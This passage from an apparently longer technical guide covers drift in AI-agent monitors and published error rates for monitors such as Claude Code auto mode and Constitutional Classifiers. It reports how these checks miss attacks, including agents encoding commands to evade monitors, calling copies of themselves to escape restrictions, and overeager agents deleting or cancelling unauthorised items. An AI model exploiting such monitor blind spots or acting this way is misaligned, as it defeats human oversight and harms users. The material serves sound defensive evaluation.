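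A reference set contains no cases involving new users, new attacks or a new monitored model, so it can't show how well the monitor handles them. A monitor can score perfectly on last year's cases and still miss most of this month's attacks. The operator should keep the old cases for comparison, add a dated group of new ones every few months, and report results for each group separately.

### Compare the distribution of scores

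An operator can compare this week's scores with those from a reference period without labelling anything. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides the scores into bins and compares the share p of reference cases in each bin with the current share q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Many companies treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test instead compares the share of cases below each score in the two periods, takes the largest difference, and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance.

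Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested how often such methods raise false alarms. He simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features, drawing each day's cases from the same data so any alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days; with 100, on 29 days; with 200, on fewer than two; and with 300 or more, on none. These results fit the PSI formula, under which chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 with ten bins and 50 cases, just below the alarm level.

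In Singh's study, the KS test best balanced detecting drift against avoiding false alarms. It raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30. When he gradually shifted people's ages by 20 years, it raised an alarm on 90% of days. Maximum mean discrepancy, another method, also raised few false alarms but missed every shift he introduced.

These false-alarm figures may be too low for real traffic. A single test at the usual 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, more than the KS test raised here across 14 features. Singh also says in his abstract that a stricter threshold, the Bonferroni correction, reduced false alarms, but the counts in his detailed results are identical with and without it.

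An operator who watches many figures for drift will get false alarms. With 20 independent daily tests at the 5% level, at least one raises a false alarm on 64% of days. Engineers who have checked a dozen of these may ignore the next one, so drift alarms have the same base-rate problem as the monitor's own alerts.

Drift in monitors is also hard to detect because the drift that matters is in a tiny part of the distribution. An FPR that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% moves 0.3% of cases across the threshold. If nothing else changes, the KS test can't detect that by comparing two days of 10,000 sessions each, because it needs a gap of about 1.9 percentage points. A daily count of flags would show the change at once, rising from about 11 to 41. With a million sessions a day, the KS test can detect the change, but it will also raise an alarm at harmless differences of 0.2 points.

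When 100 sessions in a million are malicious, comparing overall score distributions will not reveal a loss of recall. Even if every malicious session's score drops from the highest to the lowest, only 0.01% of scores change.

### Reject unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check each input for signs that the detector has never seen anything like it. Transcend, a system for malware classifiers, and its successor Transcendent, by Barbero and colleagues, give each input a score for how unusual it is. They then calculate a p-value:

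p = number of past inputs with the same verdict that were at least as unusual ÷ number of past inputs with that verdict

Suppose a monitor judges a session benign, but only 8 of 1,000 earlier benign sessions were at least as unusual, so p is 0.8%. If the minimum p for a benign verdict is 2%, the system withholds the verdict and sends the session to an analyst.

Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Its F1, averaged over time, was 0.48 overall and 0.95 on the verdicts that the best version of Transcendent kept. Analysts would have had to examine about 26 rejected apps a day. This test was fairer than the original test of Transcend, because the earlier one combined two separately collected datasets, which made the drift unusually easy to spot.

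Later results are less encouraging. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compares 16 ways of measuring a classifier's uncertainty, including four versions of Transcendent. The researchers tested them on 30 months of Android apps, up to December 2024, and retrained each classifier monthly on 400 newly labelled apps.

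None of the 16 placed more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 most uncertain apps. Picking 400 at random would have found about 12%. For nine of them, withholding uncertain verdicts lowered F1 on the verdicts that remained. The four versions of Transcendent raised that F1 by six or seven percentage points, but their ability to tell errors from correct verdicts declined faster than that of the classifiers they were built on.

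Some classifiers were wrong most often when they were most confident. With one method, 17% of the most confident 1% of verdicts were errors, about twice the average error rate. A language-model monitor can also be confidently wrong about an attack disguised as routine work, because nothing about the session looks unfamiliar. Conversely, a new product feature can make thousands of harmless sessions look unfamiliar on the same day.

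Rejection also creates a lot of review work at the scale of an AI service. Barbero and colleagues allowed up to 15% of cases to be rejected when they set their limits, which would be 150,000 of a million sessions. An operator can send only a tiny share of unfamiliar sessions to people, but a rise in the number of these sessions is still a useful warning that the traffic has changed.

### Label fresh samples

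Fresh human labels are the only direct evidence of current errors. They can also reveal a change in what the label means, if reviewers apply the current policy. However, they arrive slowly, especially for missed attacks.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a small number of human labels with labels from a language model. In one experiment, a question-answering model started receiving harder questions at step 200, and its true error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at about step 530. The language model's labels therefore helped, but the alarm still came about 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit.

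Some delay in detecting drift is unavoidable. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sequential methods accumulate evidence until it crosses a limit, and that a higher limit means fewer false alarms but a longer wait. An operator can shorten the wait by labelling extra sessions right after a known change, when drift is most likely, and can label fewer in quiet weeks.

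### Choose the repair

Recalibration, which means moving the threshold, takes minutes and works well if the monitor still ranks malicious sessions above benign ones and only the scores have shifted. It cannot fix a monitor that no longer ranks them correctly. If a monitor gave 93% of sessions the same score, as the new Mistral model did with proposals, any threshold would flag all of that 93% or none of it. Recalibration on past scores may also fail to keep the workload steady. Herzog and colleagues reset their thresholds every month to send about 12% of apps to analysts, but the actual averages ranged from 9% to 24%.

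Revising the monitor's prompt works well when there is a new policy or a new kind of harmless behaviour. In the worked example, reviewers might find that most of the 3,000 extra false flags came from the new model copying files into a backup folder. Adding a sentence to the prompt that describes these backups as harmless would prevent many of those flags. Attackers could then collect stolen files in that folder without being flagged, so the exemption should be narrow and the tests should include an attack that exploits it.

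A prompted monitor can also get new information automatically. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that adds research papers about jailbreaks to a knowledge base in date order and compares incoming prompts with that material. This can help only after someone has published the attack. The system also caught fewer jailbreaks when the researchers added prompt-injection text to the end of each one, because the added text made the jailbreaks less similar to the stored material.

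Probes and fine-tuned classifiers can be retrained. In malware detection, the usual method is to have experts label selected new samples and retrain on them, which *Trident* (2026) calls effective but costly and time-consuming. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared classifiers that never retrained, retrained on a schedule, or retrained only when a drift detector raised an alarm. Retraining after an alarm was much more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule. For a monitor, a schedule is safer if the operator can afford it, because drift detectors can easily miss a fall in recall.

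Self-labelling saves paying experts to label data, but it can make errors reinforce themselves. A detector that labels a new attack benign and retrains on that label becomes more confident that the attack is benign. *ADAPT* (2025) calls this "self-poisoning". Barbero and colleagues saw it in DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates itself. Its performance held up for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months. According to *MORPH* (2024), self-updating also lowered the F1 of an improved version by 2.65%. The ten months that Piet and colleagues studied may have been too short for such a decline to appear.

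*MORPH* found that some human labelling can limit the damage from self-labelling. People who already review a monitor's flags can correct false "malicious" labels without extra work. Attacks labelled "benign" are the more dangerous error, because nobody reads those sessions. An operator who uses self-labelling should therefore add attacks found by other means to the training data, keep a human-labelled test set out of training, and save the previous version of the monitor in case the new one does worse.

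Replacing the model inside the monitor may bring the largest improvement, but its effect is the hardest to predict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how harshly the model graded, some making it harsher and others more lenient. Agreement improved with one update of Claude Sonnet and worsened with the next. Versions of the same small model can also differ greatly. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the Qwen3-4B version that writes out its reasoning missed far less misconduct than the version that answers directly. A newer or higher-scoring model therefore needs its own threshold and tests.

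### Rerun the tests that the change affects

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Recall and FPR at the new threshold, calculated from saved scores on recent cases |
| Monitor's prompt | The whole reference set, with results for each type of misconduct and for hard benign cases |
| Retraining | The same tests, plus a time-ordered test on events later than the new training data |
| Model inside the monitor | All of the above, plus the choice of threshold, the handling of refusals, and the overlap in errors with other stages |
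| Monitored model | FPR on its own benign sessions, and recall on attacks that it carries out itself |
| Policy | Labels on the reference set, then the tests for a changed prompt, and a check that reviewers apply the new rules consistently |

As with any incident that the team has already studied, the cases that led to a repair should count separately in these tests.

A new monitored model is the hardest case, because the evidence the operator needs doesn't exist until the model is running. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns that when a monitor compares an agent's reasoning with a stored baseline, a new model version makes that baseline meaningless and produces either false alarms or false assurance. It proposes suspending the agent until the operator has built and validated a new baseline, with no exceptions for agents in its top two tiers.

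Suspending every agent after every update would be too disruptive for many companies. They can instead release the new model to a small share of users first, block its irreversible actions, and have people review more of its sessions than usual until they have reviewed enough to measure the FPR.

To test a change to the monitor, the operator can run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic and act only on the old version's flags. If the versions disagree on 0.2% of a million daily sessions, there are 2,000 disagreements a day. Reading 100 sessions that only the old version flagged and 100 that only the new one flagged takes about 33 hours, and shows which of them are real attacks that the new version would miss or newly catch. Attacks that both versions miss will not appear among the disagreements, so the operator should keep planting attacks throughout the trial.

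## Error rates reported for monitors in use

Claude Code's auto mode is probably the best-documented monitor in everyday use. Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every Claude Code plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### What auto mode checks

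Many of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic describes three tiers in the March 2026 version:

1. A fixed list approves tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Users can add rules for commands that should always run. Auto mode ignores any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands could then skip the check.
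2. Auto mode approves all file edits inside the project folder, since users can review and undo them with version control, the software that records every change to the code.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools, file operations outside the project folder and attempts to start another agent.

The classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a long prompt, which included more than twenty rules on what to block, such as destroying data, sending data to outsiders, switching off logs and skipping reviews on shared systems. Under the prompt, the classifier also had to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user's request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) did not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

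In auto mode, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

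Removing tool results can leave the classifier without the evidence it needs to judge an action. For example, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

The first of the classifier's two stages answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, the second stage receives the same prompt with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before giving a verdict. This takes little extra compute because the system has already processed nearly all the text. But the second stage has no information that the first one lacked.

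A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. The error rates below are for the classifier alone.

### Anthropic's March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| | FPR, 10,000 real actions by employees | FNR, 52 real overeager actions | FNR, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage one | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
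| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also cleared about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the data thefts that the first stage had caught.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treats this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

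The 0.4% false positive rate is based on the most data. It amounts to about 40 blocked actions, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. But all the actions came from Anthropic's employees, whose work may differ from that of its customers.

Anthropic does not explain how it established that the 10,000 actions were benign. If some of the 40 blocks were correct, the true FPR is lower. Anthropic also does not say whether the sample includes actions that the first two tiers approve automatically. If half the sample never reached the classifier, the FPR on the actions it did check would be about 0.8%.

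At 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate, precision would be 17% if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 were. Such low precision is tolerable for auto mode, where a false alarm usually leads to only one retry.

The 17% FNR is much less certain, since nine misses in 52 actions give a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% after the first stage is not a whole number of misses out of 52. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic does not explain it.)

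Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or it was flagged afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may miss a larger share of those. But employees sometimes refuse an action for reasons that have little to do with danger, and such cases would make the classifier look worse than it is.

Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs. Tuning on test data tends to make error rates look too low, and the range of 9% to 30% doesn't allow for this.

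The 5.7% false-negative rate on synthetic data thefts is more precise, with a range of about 4% to 7%, but it covers a narrower threat. The attempts included sending sensitive data to outside websites, uploading code to untrusted servers and putting passwords in web addresses. Although many were disguised, they were easier to catch than the overeager actions, probably because users seldom say anything that sounds like permission to send their passwords to outsiders.

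Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. The agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, restart faulty services or delete stored files. One request was "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

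For each request, a fixed list set out which items the agent could change. Other items had similar names but were off limits. For example, the agent might be allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 changes in simulated systems. Claude Opus then compared each change with the list. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

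| | Unauthorised: blocked | Unauthorised: allowed | FNR | Authorised: blocked | Authorised: allowed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 | 89 | 19.8% |
| 160 actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 70.3% | 22 | 47 | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits it never saw | 0 | 51 | 100% | 0 | 42 | 0% |

The 95% interval for the overall FNR is 73.8% to 87.4%. It accounts for actions in the same session tending to succeed or fail together.

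File edits that bypassed the classifier account for 51 of the 115 misses, or 44%. When the agent couldn't find the expected command for deleting stored files, it often opened the file that listed them and removed the entries. That file was inside the project folder, so auto mode approved the edits without running the classifier. The agent used the tool that was available, and Ji and colleagues don't think it was trying to evade the monitor.

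The simulation may exaggerate this problem, because editing a local list of jobs on a real cluster would not normally cancel anyone's job. But some teams keep files in their project folders that control live servers, and an edit to one of those can do damage once the system applies it. Version control helps only if someone reviews the edit before then.

Even if the classifier had checked every edit and judged each one correctly, it would still have missed 64 of 142 unauthorised actions (45%), so unseen edits are not the main reason for the high false-negative rate.

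Across the whole test, auto mode blocked 19.0% of unauthorised actions and 19.8% of authorised ones. Among the actions that the classifier checked, it blocked 29.7% of unauthorised actions and 31.9% of authorised ones. A block therefore indicated almost nothing about whether the agent had permission. The comparison is slightly unfair to auto mode, because the agent sometimes retried blocked restarts one service at a time, and each retry could add another false alarm. Service restarts produced 13 of the 22 false alarms.

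This poor result fits the classifier's design, because auto mode removes the information that the cluster returned to the agent, which the classifier would often need to tell whether a job belongs to the user. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier judges how sweeping a command looks instead of checking whether each item is authorised. The FNR was 94.4% when a request named a single item and 77.6% for the broadest requests, though differences between the tasks explain part of that gap. How explicitly the user worded the request had no consistent effect on the FNR.

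The classifier was also more suspicious when the systems were more important:

| | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Low-impact systems | 88.1% | 9.2% |
| High-impact systems | 74.7% | 34.8% |

Lowering a classifier's threshold also raises its false positive rate. With a lower threshold on high-impact systems, the classifier caught more unauthorised actions but blocked nearly four times as large a share of authorised ones.

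Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with all permission checks switched off. The agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8% with it. The difference is about four tasks and could easily be due to chance.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% were measured on different populations of dangerous actions, so they don't contradict each other. Anthropic's employees were doing ordinary work, and their agents occasionally went too far and someone noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and 56% of the agent's actions were unauthorised. They state that the two rates are not directly comparable.

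An operator can combine both figures to estimate an overall FNR, which would be about 23% if one dangerous action in ten resembled the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52. A team whose agents work on shared systems, where similar names belong to different people, should expect a higher rate. It should probably protect other people's jobs and files with ordinary access controls, since a server can check who owns a job much more reliably than this classifier can.

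### The August 2026 retest

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attack it for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure.

Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and some of the successful attacks. Anthropic then gave the classifier some of the context it had lacked, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The added context doesn't include who owns a job on a cluster.

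Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% includes attacks that Anthropic had studied while making the changes, so the miss rate for new attacks could be higher. Judging by the other figures, the difference is probably small. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss half of those plus 2% of the remaining 88%, or about 8% in total.

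Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real miss rate is not necessarily lower, though. In March, the classifier missed a larger share of well-meant overeager actions than of synthetic data thefts, because the user often seemed to have given permission.

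Anthropic gives no new FPR for the improved classifier, so the lower miss rate may have come partly from blocking more actions, including harmless ones. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, have included a blocked action since mid-May. If the FPR were 0.4% per action and errors were independent, harmless sessions averaging about 26 checked actions would be blocked at that rate. Anthropic presents the 10% as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks, but a block rate doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct.

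In addition to its study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real use. All were from May and June and had been flagged by its safety systems. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

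Measuring actual harm is useful, but this comparison has two weaknesses. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work from those who didn't. Every session in the sample had already been flagged, so both groups exclude any harm that the safety systems missed.

### How many attacks reached the monitor?

An agent may resist most attacks without help from a monitor, so a low rate of successful attacks doesn't necessarily mean that the monitor is good. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

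Without auto mode, the average success rate of prompt injections against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, which would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. Auto mode could therefore have prevented only about two attacks, far too few to estimate its recall on prompt injections.

The same test is more informative about Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which has a comparable mode called Auto-review. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access (about 137 successes) and 5.83% with Auto-review (about 42). Auto-review therefore seems to have stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

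This gives Auto-review a rough false negative rate of 31% on these attacks. The true figure could be quite different, because the attempts were repeats of only 72 scenarios and the agent may behave differently between runs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out. The test did not measure how many harmless actions either product blocked.

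### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

Unlike auto mode's classifier, the GPT-5.4 Thinking monitor that OpenAI used on its internal coding agents in March 2026 read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning.

The monitor found agents that had encoded commands to get past monitors, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

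One example shows how hard these cases are to label. An automated program asked an agent "What is the time" hundreds of times. The agent eventually replied with instructions to delete the user's login keys and claimed that an angry user insisted on it. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious prompt injection attempt. Some readers thought the agent was trying to stop the questions. Deleting the keys probably wouldn't have stopped them, but the agent may not have known that.

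OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's false negative rate on open-ended traffic, so the absence of detected sabotage is weak evidence that sabotage is rare.

One of OpenAI's monitoring researchers argued that an agent would have to plan any deliberate evasion of the monitor, and that the monitor should see this planning because the agents' reasoning is currently readable and they seem unable to control it. This is a good argument as long as both conditions hold, but a monitor that sees the reasoning may still not flag it. In the PyPI incident described earlier, a different monitor flagged far fewer of the agent's actions because it read the agent's reasoning.

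Anthropic regards the two designs as complementary. A monitor that sees only actions can catch an agent that hides its intentions, if the action itself breaks a rule, while one that also reads the reasoning can catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intentions.

AISI's figures of 0.2% to 23% for a former OpenAI monitor can't replace the missing false negative rate, because they come from artificial attacks by a different company's model.

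By 29 October 2026, OpenAI had a monitoring system with four automated layers:

| Layer | Method |
|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes |
| 1 | A model that reviews the agent's behaviour |
| 2 | An investigative agent |
| 3 | Automated investigation |

People then respond to the cases that remain. The purpose is to let them step in before an incident gets worse.

If each of four layers received only what the previous one had flagged, and passed on 95% of the attacks it received, 81% of attacks would reach a person.

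OpenAI reportedly also takes a random 5% sample of unflagged traffic, which can reveal attacks that the probes missed.

A 5% sample can contain no misses by chance. If the system missed 20 attacks in a month, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was in the sample. Finding no misses in the sample would only show, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 60 in total, regardless of the amount of traffic.

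### Misuse classifiers on chat traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for requests for help with dangerous weapons. Their published alarm rates are much lower than those of the monitors of agents, partly because they look for a narrow range of requests that few users ever make.

The original version, from 2025, raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The 2026 successor by Cunningham and colleagues has a refusal rate of 0.05%. The two measures are slightly different, since the first is an increase over an unprotected model and the second is a rate, but the successor clearly interrupts very few users.

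Neither figure is an exact FPR, because some refusals are correct. Take the refusal rate of 0.05%, and suppose that one request in 10,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the classifier catches 90% of these. Correct refusals then make up 0.009% of all requests, false alarms make up the remaining 0.041%, and precision is 18%. If attempts were four times as common, the same refusal rate would imply an FPR of about 0.014% and a precision of 72%. Someone would have to read a sample of the refused requests to find out which estimate is closer.

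The 0.38-point increase in the refusal rate may understate the classifier's false positive rate. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless request that Claude would have refused anyway, the refusal rate doesn't change.

Evidence about misses comes from artificial attacks. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the original classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so about 5% of the attacks that would have worked still got through. This rate is per attempt. If errors were independent, someone who tried 20 different attacks of this kind would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past the classifiers, unless Anthropic suspended the account first.

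Testers spent more than 1,700 hours searching for a universal jailbreak of the successor, meaning a single method that works on many forbidden questions. No attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to beat, but it can't be converted into an FNR. The testers were skilled and kept changing their methods, while ordinary attackers differ widely in skill and persistence.

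### Published error rates compared

The table covers the final output of each system, so the auto mode figures are for both stages together. A dash means the test did not measure that rate, and "unknown" means the rate would apply but there is no reliable figure.

| System and date | Unit | Population | FPR | FNR | Sample size | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Action | Employees' real actions | 0.4% | – | 10,000 | Anthropic |
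| Auto mode, March 2026 | Action | Real overeager actions that someone noticed | – | 17% (about 9% to 30%) | 52 | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Action | Synthetic data thefts | – | 5.7% | 1,000 | Anthropic |
| Auto mode, April 2026 | Action | Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 19.8% | 81.0% | 253 | Ji and colleagues |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attack | Attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Unknown | 7% | Unknown | Apollo Research, reported by Anthropic |
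| Codex Auto-review, July 2026 | Attack attempt | Prompt injections | Unknown | About 31%, calculated from success rates | 720 per setting | Trajectory Labs, paid by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's internal monitor, March 2026 | Transcript | Internal coding agents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's former monitor with GPT-5.4, 2026 | Transcript | Artificial attacks, five methods | Unknown | 0.2% to 23% | 30 tasks | AISI |
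| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Conversation | Production chat traffic | Unknown; refusals rose by 0.38 points | Unknown | 5,000 | Anthropic |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Prompt | Synthetic jailbreaks | – | About 5% of attacks that would have worked | 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Request | Production chat traffic | At most about 0.05% | Unknown | Unknown | Anthropic |
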